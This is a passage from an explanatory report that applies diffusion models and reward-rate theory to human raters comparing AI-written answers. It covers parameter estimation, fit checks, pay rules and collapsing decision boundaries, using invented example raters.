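This formula follows from a property of the noise. By any fixed time t, the noise has contributed x − vt to the evidence, and the average square of that contribution is t. At the moment of decision, the average square equals the mean decision time. At that moment x² is b², and which boundary x has reached is independent of how long it took. Expanding the square therefore gives the average squared decision time, and subtracting the square of the mean decision time gives V.

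Replacing tanh(bv) with 2P − 1 and b with L/(2v), then solving for v, gives the three EZ equations for a rater who is right more than half the time:

v = (L · [P − ½ − L · P(1 − P)] / V)^(1/4)

b = L / (2v)

Non-decision time = M − (b/v)(2P − 1)

Suppose Ana gets 176 of 200 items right, with a mean response time of 1.26 minutes and a variance of 0.34. L is ln(0.88/0.12), or 1.99, and the expression in square brackets is 0.38 − 1.99 × 0.1056, or 0.170. Multiplying these gives 0.338, dividing by the variance gives 0.99, and the fourth root is 1.00. Her boundary is 1.99/2, or 1.00, and her mean decision time is 0.76 minutes, which leaves 0.50 minutes of non-decision time.

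The table repeats the calculation for Ben and shows how Ana's estimates change when her data include one long interruption or leave out her slowest answers. All the data are invented, and accuracy is 88% in every row.

| Data | Mean (min) | Variance (min²) | v | b | Non-decision time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.26 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 3.55 | 5.47 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.5 |
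| Ana, with one item logged at 10 minutes | 1.30 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 1.20 | 0.2 |
| Ana, with one item logged at 30 minutes | 1.40 | 4.45 | 0.52 | 1.90 | −1.3 |
| Ana, without her slowest 3% of answers | 1.20 | 0.21 | 1.13 | 0.88 | 0.6 |

A single half-hour break in 200 items makes Ana look almost exactly like Ben. Her estimated non-decision time also comes out negative, which is impossible, so an analyst can at least tell that something is wrong. A ten-minute break distorts the estimates less, but the error is harder to notice because the non-decision time doesn't come out negative.

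The three-standard-deviation rule would remove both breaks. But when applied to Ana's clean data, it would discard about 3% of her real decisions, making her estimated drift rate 13% too high and her estimated boundary 12% too low (last row of the table). If the team applies the rule to every rater, the errors should be similar for all of them, so comparisons between raters would be less distorted than the individual estimates.

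Unit errors can do as much damage. *The EZ-Diffusion Model*, an online calculator for the method, warns that converting a variance from milliseconds to seconds means dividing by 1,000,000, not 1,000. Converting one from seconds to minutes means dividing by 3,600. The calculator returns the distance between the boundaries, which is 2b.

### Checking the fit

The EZ equations calculate three parameters from three statistics: accuracy and the mean and variance of response times. The fitted model therefore reproduces those statistics exactly even when it is wrong, so testing it requires some other feature of the data. Boag et al. recommend comparing predicted and observed response times at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, as well as accuracy, for each person and condition.

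With Ana's estimates, the simple model predicts that she gives 10% of her answers within 0.73 minutes, half within 1.09 and 90% within 2.02. For Ben, the same percentiles are 1.40, 2.87 and 6.59 minutes. If the recorded times are far from these values, the manager shouldn't read v as ability or b as caution. The model also predicts the same mean time for right and wrong picks, so a large gap between the recorded means is another sign that a rater's data need a fuller model.

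### Fuller methods and the number of items

Full likelihood fitting uses every pick and every response time. A program calculates how probable the observed data would be under a given set of parameters, then searches for the set that makes them most probable. This approach can give easy and hard items separate drift rates and include a prior leaning or variation between trials. The search takes some skill with numerical methods because, as Vandekerckhove and Tuerlinckx (2007) point out in *Fitting the Ratcliff diffusion model to experimental data*, no formula gives the answer directly.

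Hierarchical Bayesian fitting estimates all the raters' parameters together, assuming they come from a common distribution. It pulls uncertain estimates towards the group average. This helps when each rater has judged few items, but it can make an unusual rater look ordinary until there is enough data.

Boag et al. say that reasonably precise individual estimates require about 200 trials per condition, and they see little benefit beyond 500. Very simple models may need only 50 to 100 trials, while estimates of how much a parameter varies between trials may need several thousand. They suggest hierarchical fitting when data are scarce, but give no separate trial count for it. They generally advise simulating data from known parameters, fitting the model to those data, and checking whether the fit recovers the parameters.

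For EZ-diffusion, the simple model gives approximate standard errors without simulation. With 200 items and 88% accuracy, the standard error is about 9% of the drift rate and 6% of the boundary. With 50 items, these rise to 19% and 12%, which is still usually enough to tell Ana from Ben. But to have an 80% chance of detecting that one rater's drift rate is only 20% higher than another's, a team would need about 800 items from each. That is 17 hours of work at Ana's pace and 47 at Ben's, all on items with known answers. These figures assume clean data. In most rating jobs, EZ-diffusion is therefore best used to find large differences between raters, since it is too imprecise for a detailed ranking.

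### Raters who see different items

Raters rarely judge the same items, so any method that ignores difficulty can give misleading results. Suppose two identical raters have a boundary of 1 and a drift rate of 1 on clear items and 0.25 on close ones. One receives 80% clear items and the other 20%. With plenty of data, EZ-diffusion would correctly estimate both boundaries at about 1, but it would estimate the drift rates at 0.80 and 0.37. A manager would wrongly conclude that the first rater was more than twice as able as the second.

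Test designers have a similar problem when students answer different questions. They use item response theory, which estimates each person's ability and each question's difficulty together. Van der Maas and colleagues (2011), among others, combined this theory with the diffusion model. Kang, Molenaar and Ratcliff (2023) explain in *A Modeling Framework to Examine Psychological Processes Underlying Ordinal Responses* that such models split both the drift rate and the boundary into a person part and an item part.

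A simple way to split the drift rate is to subtract the item's difficulty from the rater's ability. The accuracy formula becomes

Probability correct = 1 / (1 + exp(−2b(ability − difficulty))),

which is a standard formula in item response theory. Another way is to divide ability by difficulty. The two versions give opposite advice about the hardest items. With subtraction, the drift rate turns negative when difficulty exceeds ability, so a more careful rater is wrong more often. This could describe a fluent false claim that looks better the longer a non-expert studies it. With division, the drift rate is always positive and a higher boundary always improves accuracy. If raters fall clearly below 50% on some items with known answers, the division model can't be right for those items.

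These models suit rating work because they estimate an item's difficulty from everyone who judged it, and can then adjust for the mix of items each rater received. This works only if raters share some items. If no two raters judge the same item, a low score could mean a weak rater or hard items, and no one can tell which from the data. A team should therefore give all raters a common set of items and assign the rest at random.

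Splitting the boundary by item type is harder to justify. In the standard model, people set their boundary before an item appears, so it can't depend on the item. A rater who notices at once that an answer is long, or gives medical advice, might still raise the boundary before starting to read. But a rater who becomes more careful partway through, after finding a suspicious claim, violates the model's assumptions.

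Kang and colleagues note that few studies have applied diffusion item-response models to real data. The models also require two response options, so Kang and colleagues developed versions for ordered scales, such as five points from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and tested them on questionnaires about three motivation-related traits. Three versions described the responses and response times reasonably well, but the best-fitting version differed between traits. In principle, a similar model could handle a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". But Kang and colleagues consider answering a personality question simpler than solving a hard calculus problem, and comparing two long technical answers may be more like solving the calculus problem.

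Much, Mutak and colleagues (2026), in *Disengage When Returns Diminish*, doubt that diffusion models suit test questions at all. A constant drift rate means that evidence keeps growing on average for as long as a person works, whereas a test-taker eventually runs out of relevant knowledge. In their alternative, information levels off in the same way as the speed–accuracy function, but with no starting delay:

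I(t) = μ(1 − exp(−αt)).

Here μ is the most information the person could reach, and α is how quickly they approach it. They answer correctly once I(t) reaches the amount the question requires. They give up if their rate of progress falls below the minimum they will tolerate. In one illustration, a test-taker gives up a little after time 5 on a question they would have solved at about time 8.

This model distinguishes a rater who gives up too soon from one who will never find the answer. A manager who asks for more persistence would help only the first. The model fitted accuracy and response times well in two sets of test data, but it isn't ready for comparing raters. Much and colleagues fitted each question separately, so they could not separate the person's contribution from the question's. Their basic model also counts everyone who gives up as wrong, but a rater choosing between two answers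 can give up, guess, and still be right half the time.

### Does hurrying change only the boundary?

The forecasts for Ana and Ben assume that instructions to be fast or careful change only the boundary. Psychologists call this assumption selective influence, and it also requires that the difficulty of the items change only the drift rate. If hurrying people also lowers their drift rate, their accuracy falls more than the model predicts. For a rater with a drift rate of 1, lowering the boundary from 2 to 1 reduces accuracy from 98% to 88%. If the drift rate also drops to 0.8, accuracy falls to 83%.

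The moving-dots experiment by Ratcliff and McKoon and an earlier experiment by Ratcliff and Rouder supported the assumption that time pressure changes only caution. But Boag et al. cite a 2014 study by Rae and colleagues in which time pressure changed both caution and ability, and several later studies repeated the result. In other experiments, instructions to hurry also shortened non-decision time.

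In a 2019 blind test, Dutilh and colleagues gave 17 teams of researchers 14 pairs of data sets from a task with moving dots and asked whether each pair differed in difficulty, caution, bias, some combination of these, or not at all. Smith and Lilburn (2020), in *Vision for the blind*, report that inferences from the full diffusion model were right 73% of the time. Many of the errors were false reports that non-decision time had changed, and excluding those errors, the best analysis was right 93% of the time. Some teams also mistook a change in instructions for a change in both caution and difficulty. In a rating job, the same mistake would make a hurried rater seem less able. Teams that used simple models, or only inspected the data by eye, often did well too.

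Smith and Lilburn attribute much of this failure to the task. The standard model assumes that evidence arrives at full strength from the start, but people may need around 400 milliseconds to form a clear impression of how a field of dots is moving. When they reanalysed the data with a model in which evidence builds up gradually, the fit improved and the estimates made more sense. Their explanation is plausible for moving dots, and it raises the same concern about rating work, where evidence starts even more gradually because a rater has to read the prompt and at least part of both answers before there is much to compare.

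Rafiei and Rahnev (2021) ran a stricter test in *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model*. Twenty people each made 5,000 judgments about which way a briefly flashed striped patch was tilted. The experiment combined five levels of contrast, which made the task easier or harder, with five levels of time pressure, from "extremely fast" to "extremely slow". The main analysis left out five people who had not sped up enough in the fastest condition, but including them gave very similar results.

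Three measures fell and then rose as time pressure eased: the difference in response time between errors and correct answers, the standard deviation of response times divided by their mean, and the skewness of response times. Errors were 13 milliseconds faster than correct answers in the "extremely fast" condition, 38 milliseconds faster in the "fast" condition and 51 milliseconds slower in the "extremely slow" condition.

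Rafiei and Rahnev then fitted a diffusion model in which time pressure could change only the boundary and contrast could change only the drift rate. The model reproduced none of the three curves with either of two standard software packages. When they fitted every condition separately and let nearly all the parameters vary, the model captured the patterns better but still imperfectly. In those fits, easing the time pressure changed the drift rate by 2.9 standard deviations and the boundary by 2.5. Contrast mainly changed the drift rate, as the model predicts, but it also affected the other parameters.

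This is strong evidence against the strict assumption in that task, but two of the three curves are U-shaped only because of the "extremely fast" condition, in which people were barely better than chance. Without that condition, the restricted model could account for skewness but not for the other two measures. Rafiei and Rahnev acknowledge that fitting every condition separately doesn't show that all the parameters had to change. Ratcliff and Kang replied later in 2021 that the diffusion model can explain the effects if some of the responses are fast guesses.

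Boag et al. treat selective influence as useful but not essential, provided the model fits the data well. They advise fitting the model with and without this assumption, then checking whether the extra flexibility is worth having. For a rating team, the safest comparison is between raters who worked under the same instructions, time limits and pay. Comparing a hurried rater with an unhurried one could make the hurried rater look less able than they are.

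The fits described here used laboratory judgments, questionnaires or test questions, not ratings of AI-written text. A team that wants to act on these estimates should test the assumption on its own raters. Each rater could judge clear and close items with known answers, with instructions to work quickly in some blocks and carefully in others. At 200 items for each of the four combinations of item type and instruction, each rater would judge 800, though a hierarchical fit may need fewer. If the instructions change only the boundary, the team can use the model to forecast the effect of asking raters to slow down. If they also change the drift rate, the team should rely on the accuracy it measured under each instruction.

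## Predicting how fast raters will work under a pay rule

The diffusion model predicts Ana's speed and accuracy from her boundary, but it doesn't explain why she chooses that boundary. Gold and Shadlen proposed in 2002 that people choose the one that maximises their reward rate, which is expected reward divided by total time spent, including the time between items. If this is right, a manager can work out from a pay rule how carefully raters will read. In laboratory tests, people adjust their boundaries in the predicted direction, but on average they are more careful than they would be if they were maximising their reward rate.

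### The best boundary

Suppose a correct answer earns one unit and an error earns nothing. Let F be the fixed time per item, which is non-decision time plus any wait before the next item. Then

Reward rate = P / (T + F),

where P is the probability of being correct and T is the mean decision time. A higher boundary raises P, but the rater gets through fewer items. Substituting the model's formulas for P and T and turning the fraction upside down gives the average time it takes to earn one unit:

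b/v + F + (F − b/v) · exp(−2bv).

This time is shortest where its slope with respect to b is zero, which happens when

exp(2bv) − 1 = 2v(vF − b).

*Do humans produce the speed–accuracy trade-off that maximizes reward rate?* (Bogacz, Hu and colleagues, 2010) uses the same condition with different symbols. The left side rises with b and the right side falls, so there is exactly one best boundary. No formula gives this boundary directly, but you can find it with a spreadsheet.

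Ana has a drift rate of 1 per minute and half a minute of non-decision time. If the next item appears at once, F is 0.5 and her best boundary is 0.22. At that boundary she would weigh the evidence for about three seconds per item, be right 61% of the time and give 67 correct answers an hour. At her actual boundary of 1, she is right 88% of the time but gives only 42 correct answers an hour, so she earns over a third less than she could.

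If an error costs as much as a correct answer earns, the condition simplifies to sinh(bv) = v√F, where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. The table gives Ana's best boundary under several pay rules.

| Pay rule | Fixed time (min) | Best boundary | Accuracy | Decision time | Items per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer pays, none checked | 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0 s | 120 |
| Only correct answers pay | 0.5 | 0.22 | 61% | 3 s | 109 |
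| Errors cost what correct answers earn | 0.5 | 0.66 | 79% | 23 s | 68 |
| Only correct answers pay | 5 | 1.09 | 90% | 52 s | 10 |
| Errors cost what correct answers earn | 5 | 1.54 | 96% | 85 s | 9 |
| Only correct answers pay, 4.5-minute wait after each error | 0.5 | 1.09 | 90% | 52 s | 33 |

### What the model predicts about per-task pay

A rater who earns the same for every answer has no financial reason to read the text. Checking a small share of answers hardly changes this. If a team checks one answer in ten and withholds pay for the errors it finds, Ana's best boundary is 0.01 and her accuracy is 51%, because an error still earns 90% of full pay on average. To match the incentive from checking every answer, the team would have to withhold her pay for that item and nine others each time it found an error. This assumes that she knows the checking rate and cares only about her average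 earnings.

Longer gaps between items should make raters slower and more accurate, because they have fewer chances to earn per hour. Delaying raters only after errors moves the best boundary as far as an equal delay after every item, but wastes much less time (see the last row of the table). Neither delay will work as predicted if raters can do other paid work while waiting.

**Difficulty.** The best decision time is longest for items of medium difficulty. With five minutes of fixed time and pay for correct answers only, the best decision time is 20 seconds at a drift rate of 0.25, 52 seconds at a drift rate of 1 and 9 seconds at a drift rate of 4. Evidence on very hard items comes too slowly to be worth waiting for, and very easy items need only a little. The best decision time peaks at about a fifth of the fixed time, when the error rate is around 18%.

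To follow this policy, raters need to know how hard an item is before they start. Khodadadi, Fakhari and Busemeyer (2014), in *Learning to maximize reward rate*, analyse batches in which a cue before each item identifies its type. The best boundary for one type then depends on the others, because time spent on one item leaves less for the rest. If half of Ana's items are easy, with a drift rate of 1, and half are hard, with a drift rate of 0.25, she should spend 13 seconds on each hard item, compared with 20 if all her items were hard, and 59 seconds on each easy item, compared with 52 if all were easy.

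**Level of pay.** Doubling both the payment for a correct answer and the fine for an error doubles the reward rate at every boundary, so the best boundary stays the same. In this model, pay affects the best boundary only through its structure.

These predictions leave out the minute or so that a rater may have to spend reading before comparing anything. Ana can skip that minute by guessing. If she is paid for each correct answer with no penalty for errors, and handling an item takes half a minute, guessing gives her 60 correct answers an hour, while reading first gives her at most 25. Even a perfect rater earns only twice as much per item as a guesser, so reading earns her more only if it less than doubles the time per item. If each error instead loses her as much as a correct answer earns, guessing earns nothing on average, and Ana earns the most by reading and being right 89% of the time.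 Whether raters read long texts at all may therefore depend on whether errors are penalized.

### Laboratory tests

Bogacz and colleagues ran two experiments, mostly with students. Participants earned one cent for each correct choice, and the top earner in each group of 20 also won $100. Blocks had a fixed duration, so slower people made fewer choices. The delay between a response and the next item was 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds, or else 0.5 seconds after a correct choice and 2 seconds after an error. Participants heard a beep after each correct choice. They knew that the delays varied but not how long they were.

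In the first experiment, 20 people judged the direction of moving dots in five seven-minute blocks. As the delay after every response grew from 0.5 to 2 seconds, they slowed down and made fewer errors, as the model predicts. Their boundaries were too high on average, most clearly at the short delays. The model also predicts that people will behave the same whether a 2-second delay follows every response or only errors, but both speed and accuracy differed between the two.

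The second experiment had 60 new participants, who judged whether more or less than half of a 100-cell grid contained asterisks. The grid held 40 or 60 asterisks in easy blocks and 47 or 53 in difficult blocks. Average boundaries were significantly above the best value in seven of the eight combinations of delay and difficulty. Across both experiments, people took longest, relative to the delay, when their error rate was between 15% and 20%, which fits the predicted peak at 18%, although they took longer at that peak than they should have.

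Some people were much further off than others. The lowest-earning tenth (eight people) included some whose decision times were ten times as long as other participants'. The top 30% of earners matched the predicted relation between speed and errors well. In the second experiment, the better-earning half had average boundaries close to the best value in all but one condition, and treated the two kinds of 2-second delay alike. But people near the best boundary will tend to earn more, so selecting high earners partly selects those who fit the theory, and these results support it less than they seem to. Participants' ratings of how much the cents or the prize motivated them did not predict how close they came to the best boundary.

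A few early participants in the second experiment held one key down throughout some blocks, which gave them response times of zero and about 50% accuracy. Bogacz and colleagues then made participants release both keys before each new item. A rating team could likewise expect raters to answer without reading wherever guessing pays nearly as well.

### What practice and feedback change

Simen, Contreras and colleagues (2009) also tested the theory in *Reward rate optimization in two-alternative decision making*. Khodadadi and colleagues describe one of the experiments, in which people judged moving dots in four-minute blocks that differed only in the delay between items. They also report that participants in this study and in later work by Balci and colleagues (2011) set boundaries close to the best value after extensive training. *Of monkeys and men*, a paper on impatience in perceptual decisions,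 cites Balci and colleagues, along with Starns and Ratcliff, for the finding that some people favour accuracy over reward rate, at least until they know the task well.

Khodadadi and colleagues built a learning model that follows the same pattern. It starts with boundaries that are too high and lowers them as it learns how much each one earns.

Myung and Busemeyer's 1989 experiment is closer to checking a text, because participants took in information piece by piece. They saw the results of one medical test after another, decided when to stop and give a diagnosis, and were told to keep the combined cost of tests and errors low. Their stopping points took hundreds of diagnoses to get close to the best value. For Ana, 300 items with five minutes of fixed time each would take about 29 hours. She would also need to learn whether each of her judgments was right, which is impossible when most items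 have no known answer. New raters are therefore likely to keep the pace they brought from elsewhere for a long time.

Other results are more favourable to the theory. In *Tuning the speed-accuracy trade-off to maximize reward rate in multisensory decision-making*, Drugowitsch, DeAngelis and colleagues (2015) reanalysed data from a task that combined information from several senses and found near-optimal reward rates. Many rating jobs offer a fixed number of items instead of a fixed shift, and raters might treat the two differently. In *People are at least as good at optimizing reward rate*, Taylor, Brown and Evans (2025) compared equivalent versions of a task and found that people optimised reward rate at least as well with a fixed number of trials as with a fixed time.

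### Why people are usually too careful

One explanation is that people dislike being wrong, regardless of how errors affect their pay. Maddox and Bohil argued in 1998 that people pursue a mixture of reward and accuracy. Bogacz and colleagues model one version of this idea as a fine that people impose on themselves for each error. If Ana's self-imposed fine equals the payment for a correct answer, she will behave as in the third row of the table, with 79% accuracy instead of 61%, even though her employer doesn't fine her.

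This explanation makes the odd prediction that higher pay would lower Ana's optimal accuracy. If the private fine is worth a fixed amount of money, doubling the payment per correct answer halves the fine's weight relative to the payment, and her optimal accuracy falls from 79% to 70%. Bogacz and colleagues always paid one cent per correct answer, so their experiments could not test this.

People may also misjudge time. Someone who overestimates the gap between items will set too high a boundary. If Ana believes her fixed time is one minute when it is half a minute, she will aim for 69% accuracy instead of 61%. Uncertainty about time can also lead her to aim above the best boundary, even if her estimates are right on average, because she loses less money by setting it too high than by setting it too low by the same amount. With five minutes of fixed time, she loses 3% of her earnings if her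 boundary is 0.5 too high and 6% if it is 0.5 too low.

The same asymmetry makes excessive caution harder to unlearn than excessive haste. When the boundary is too low, earnings change quickly with it, so a person can notice that more care raises them. Above the best value the curve is flatter, and a 3% difference is easy to miss amid normal variation in earnings. The improvement with training fits an explanation based on learning and timing better than one based on a permanent preference for accuracy. But training could also make people mind their errors less, and these explanations can all be true at once.

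A rating team can use the reward-rate model to estimate a rough lower limit on how careful raters will be if they want to maximise their pay. Most participants in these experiments were more careful than this limit. But nearly all of them were students working for about an hour, and experienced raters who depend on the income might come closer to it.

### Rewards that raise both speed and accuracy

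Pay can make people both faster and more accurate. If it affected only the boundary, they would have to take longer to become more accurate. In two eye-movement experiments, one disc on a screen lit up as a distractor, then another lit up as the target, and people had to look at the target. *Reward Pays the Cost of Noise Reduction in Motor and Cognitive Control* reports that 39 people began their eye movements after 271 milliseconds on average when up to 50 pence was at stake and after 281 milliseconds when nothing was. They also looked at the distractor less often when they could win money.

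Wolf and Lappe (2022), in *Motivation by reward jointly improves speed and accuracy*, adapted the task for 36 people, who could earn up to ten euro cents on some trials and nothing on others. Reward again made them both faster and more accurate. In a diffusion model, this change corresponded to a higher drift rate as well as a different boundary. In another part of the experiment, people who looked at the correct disc saw a pattern they needed for a second task. This made them faster but less accurate, which corresponded to a change in the boundary alone.

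Both tasks paid less for slower responses, and the movements took about a quarter of a second. Raters may not be able to sustain that level of effort over an afternoon of reading. If better pay makes them concentrate, their drift rate will rise, and a forecast based only on the boundary will underestimate their accuracy. A team can check this by estimating drift rate and boundary before and after a change in pay.

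### When the payoff is the worth of the chosen answer

Reward-rate theory assumes that one option is right and the other wrong. Pirrone, Stafford and Marshall (2014), in *When natural selection should optimize speed-accuracy trade-offs*, object that in most natural decisions the reward is the value of the chosen option. An animal choosing between two pieces of food gets the value of the one it takes, even if the other was better. If both are equally good, it can't choose wrongly, so it should take either one immediately. A diffusion process with a constant boundary, however, takes longest when the options are equal.

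Pirrone and colleagues accept that some natural decisions have right and wrong answers, such as whether an approaching animal is a predator. They also accept that a diffusion model can handle value-based choices if its user sets the payoffs separately for each pair of options, but they argue that a decision-maker rarely knows those values in advance. As an alternative, they describe a model by Pais and colleagues of how honeybees choose nest sites, in which the decision depends on how good the options are overall as well as on the difference between them. In this model, the bees soon pick at random between two equally good sites but put off choosing between two equally poor ones, and a better third site can end the deadlock.

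The objection has little force for verifiers, whose verdicts are right or wrong, and it matters less for raters who are paid for matching a known answer. It matters most when people choose between two answers for their own use, because picking the wrong one then does them almost no harm if the two are nearly equal. Developers may be in a similar position, if preferring a slightly worse answer harms a reward model less than preferring a much worse one. In that case, a pay rule that fines all errors equally would make raters deliberate too long on close pairs.

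A rating team could use its own logs to run a test based on the honeybee model. If raters respond only to the difference in quality between two answers, two excellent answers should take as long to compare as two poor ones that differ by the same amount. If overall quality matters too, raters should compare the excellent pair faster.

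## Whether raters settle for less evidence as time passes

The reward-rate calculation gives Ana one boundary for each pay rule, and that boundary stays the same however long she reads. Real raters may lower theirs as time passes. Someone who has spent four minutes on a pair without reaching a view may pick the answer that looks slightly better, on evidence that would not have satisfied them after one minute. Psychologists call this a collapsing boundary. If raters have one, their slowest picks rest on the least evidence, and a team would be wrong to trust those picks because they look careful.

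### Falling boundaries and urgency signals

The simplest falling boundary is a straight line, b(t) = b₀ − ut, where b₀ is its height when the item appears and u is the drop per minute. An urgency signal has a similar effect with a fixed boundary. The signal grows with time and magnifies the evidence, so a small lead late counts as much as a large lead early. If the signal multiplies the whole running total x by a factor g(t), it is mathematically equivalent to a falling boundary, because x·g(t) reaches the fixed boundary b exactly when x reaches b/g(t). For example, doubling the factor over two minutes has the same effect as halving the boundary over that time.

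The two mechanisms differ if the signal multiplies only recent evidence. *A method, framework, and tutorial for efficiently simulating models of decision-making* describes one such model, called *urgency gating*. In this model, people barely accumulate evidence, because old evidence fades with a time constant of under 250 milliseconds. The growing signal multiplies what remains, including the noise. Winkel, Keuken and colleagues (2014) argue against this model in *Early evidence affects later decisions* and conclude that response times can't be explained without accumulation. A rater who kept only the last quarter-second of reading couldn't compare two answers anyway. A milder version, in which the last paragraph the rater reads counts for more than it should, is more plausible.

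Researchers who record from neurons have more data to work with. *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making* describes monkeys in which activity in one brain area rose with time regardless of the evidence, and rose more steeply under speed pressure. A rating team has only picks and response times, which usually can't distinguish a falling boundary from an urgency signal, so "falling boundary" refers to both from here on.

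### Still being undecided is a clue

The main argument for lowering the boundary applies when items differ in difficulty and the rater can't tell how hard each one is. Suppose easy items (v = 1) and hard ones (v = 0.1) are equally common, and Ana keeps her boundary at 1. After two minutes she is still undecided on 4.4% of the easy items and 10.7% of the hard ones. The chance that an undecided item is easy is therefore 4.4/(4.4 + 10.7), or 29%.

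| Minutes spent | Easy items still undecided | Hard items still undecided | Chance that an undecided item is easy | Accuracy of picks made at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 68% | 46% | 73% |
| 1 | 25% | 37% | 40% | 71% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 10.7% | 29% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.14% | 0.90% | 13% | 61% |

Ana's running total changes these chances only a little. At two minutes, the item has a 27% chance of being easy if her total is at zero and 36% if it is about to reach a boundary.

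If the item is hard, continuing to the boundary will take her about 50 more seconds on average and give her a 55% chance of being right, compared with 50% for a guess. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what else she could do with the time. With five minutes of fixed time per item and pay for correct answers only, her best boundary is 1.09 in a batch of easy items and 0.25 in a batch of hard ones. In a mixed batch, she should start with a boundary between these values and lower it as the item comes to look hard.

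By the same reasoning, the best boundary can also rise as time passes. If the two drift rates are 4 and 1, the best boundaries for separate batches are 0.63 and 1.09, so an item that is taking a long time is probably a hard one and deserves a higher boundary. Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Indecision by Changing the Decision Boundary*, work this out in full for a model in which evidence arrives in discrete steps. They find that the best boundary falls when some items are extremely hard or impossible, but may stay level or rise when the hard items are only moderately hard. Rating batches probably contain many near-impossible items, since two answers from the same language model are often about equally good.

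### Deadlines, costs and near-ties

A deadline can justify a falling boundary even if every item is equally hard. Frazier and Yu showed this in *Sequential hypothesis testing under stochastic deadlines* (2008) for people who don't know exactly when time will run out. If they lose the reward by missing the deadline, they should accept weaker evidence as the risk of missing it grows. Raters are in this position when a rating page expires without showing a clock.

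The cost of reading may also rise the longer a rater reads. Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Accumulating Evidence in Perceptual Decision Making*, estimated the cost of each further moment of evidence for two monkeys and six people who judged moving dots. The cost was neither zero nor constant, and the best boundary falls when the cost rises with time. But the estimate assumes that people stop at the best moment, and *Of monkeys and men* points out that the human participants' pay did not depend on their performance.

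These two arguments also predict boundaries of different shapes. Bornstein and Shvartsman (2015), in *Distinguishing between descriptive and rational approaches to collapsing decision bounds*, note that Frazier and Yu's boundary is concave, so it drops slowly at first and steeply near the end. Drugowitsch and colleagues derived a convex boundary, which drops mostly early on.

*Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2018) shows why people might settle for less evidence over time even without a deadline or a rising cost. In its model, a person chooses between two options of unknown value, pays a constant cost per unit of time to learn about them, and receives the value of the one they choose. Someone who is still undecided after a long time has learned that the options are probably close in value, so a wrong choice would lose them little. The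 estimated advantage they require before choosing therefore shrinks towards zero. Quick choices are then right more often than slow ones, provided the person's initial beliefs were accurate. The model fits people who choose an answer for their own use better than it fits paid raters.

### Fitting the two kinds of boundary to data

Choices and response times make it hard to tell whether people actually lower their boundary as they should, because a constant boundary can produce similar data. Late choices are less accurate under a falling boundary, but the table shows the same decline under a constant one. The slowest responses are more informative, since a falling boundary cuts some of them short and makes the distribution of response times less skewed. In a rating log, however, those are also the response times most likely to include time away from the task.

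In *Revisiting the Evidence for Collapsing Boundaries and Urgency Signals in Perceptual Decision-Making*, Hawkins, Forstmann and colleagues (2015) compared models with constant and falling boundaries on nine data sets from people and monkeys, covering three kinds of task. They found that the evidence favoured constant boundaries overall. According to Bornstein and Shvartsman, constant boundaries fit most of the people better, while falling boundaries fit most of the monkeys better.

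Practice may explain the split, because laboratory monkeys train for far longer than people do. One human experiment with extensive training favoured falling boundaries, and a replication without that training favoured constant ones. Bornstein and Shvartsman also object that the comparison did not concentrate on tasks where theory predicts a falling boundary, which would best distinguish the two models. The objection is fair, but most people in ordinary laboratory tasks still seem to keep their boundary constant. *Comparing fixed and collapsing boundary versions of the diffusion model* (2016) found the same pattern in all six of its human experiments, four on judging numbers of objects and two on judging motion.

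Falling boundaries do better under particular conditions:

- **Deadlines.** In *Transcutaneous vagus nerve stimulation boosts evidence accumulation during perceptual decision making*, participants had 2.5 seconds to respond. A straight-line fall fitted better than a constant boundary, even after a penalty for the extra parameter.
- **Choices by value.** *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* found that falling boundaries described such choices well, and cites a similar result for moving dots with a deadline.
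- **Conflict between options.** In the model that fitted best in *Basal ganglia components have distinct computational roles in decision-making dynamics under conflict*, the start and shape of the fall depended on how strongly the options conflicted and how easy they were to tell apart. It matched the slowest responses better than a constant boundary with variation between trials.
- **Unpredictable signals.** Palestro, Weichart and colleagues (2018), in *Some task demands induce collapsing bounds*, found strong evidence for a fall when people answered at their own pace on some trials and at a signal on others. A rating team that interrupts its raters at random to measure accuracy over time may therefore change the behaviour it wants to measure.

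### Watching the boundary directly

Two studies avoided most of the fitting problem by showing people the evidence one piece at a time, so the researchers knew how much each person had seen before stopping.

Malhotra and colleagues had 24 people guide a Pac-Man character to one of two paths in games of fixed length. Five arrows appeared each second, pointing up or down. In easy games each arrow was right 70% of the time, and in difficult games the arrows gave no information. Mixed games combined both kinds of trial in an unpredictable order, and players could not tell which kind they were on. The best decision boundary, meaning the amount of evidence to require before choosing, stays level during a trial in easy games and falls in mixed ones.

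Players did lower their boundary faster in mixed games than in easy ones. On average, it fell by roughly one arrow's worth of evidence for every two arrows shown in mixed games, and by about one for every five in easy games. The analysis excluded two players who did no better than chance in mixed games. For the other 22, a boundary that changed with time fit better than a fixed one for 15 players in mixed games and 13 in easy games. Four follow-up experiments, each with 24 people and different stimuli, mostly repeated this pattern. In one of them, which combined faster evidence with equal waits after right and wrong answers, the difference between easy and mixed games was not statistically clear.

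Malhotra and colleagues suggest that people lower the boundary even when every item is equally hard because this mistake does little harm. In their games, a rising boundary hurt players' results much more than a falling one, so a player who was unsure of the best policy did well to err on the falling side. Calder-Travis, Charles and colleagues, in *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions*, mention another possible reason. The quality of a person's processing may vary from one attempt to the next, so items that look identical to the experimenter may differ in difficulty for the person judging them.

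Kalburge, Dallstream and colleagues (2026), in *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules*, found that the boundary, the amount of evidence at which people decide, fell much less. Their participants, three groups of 60, watched a pigeon wander across a screen and pressed a key when they thought they knew which of two piles of seed it was heading for. The pigeon's position was the running total of the evidence, so its distance from the centre when they pressed the key gave the boundary directly. Boundaries stayed almost level, and they did not fall noticeably faster when strong and weak evidence were mixed unpredictably.

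The participants could adjust their boundaries within a trial when they had a reason to. In one version, a timer counted down to a moment when the evidence would become stronger or weaker. After that moment, boundaries were higher if the evidence had become stronger than if it had become weaker.

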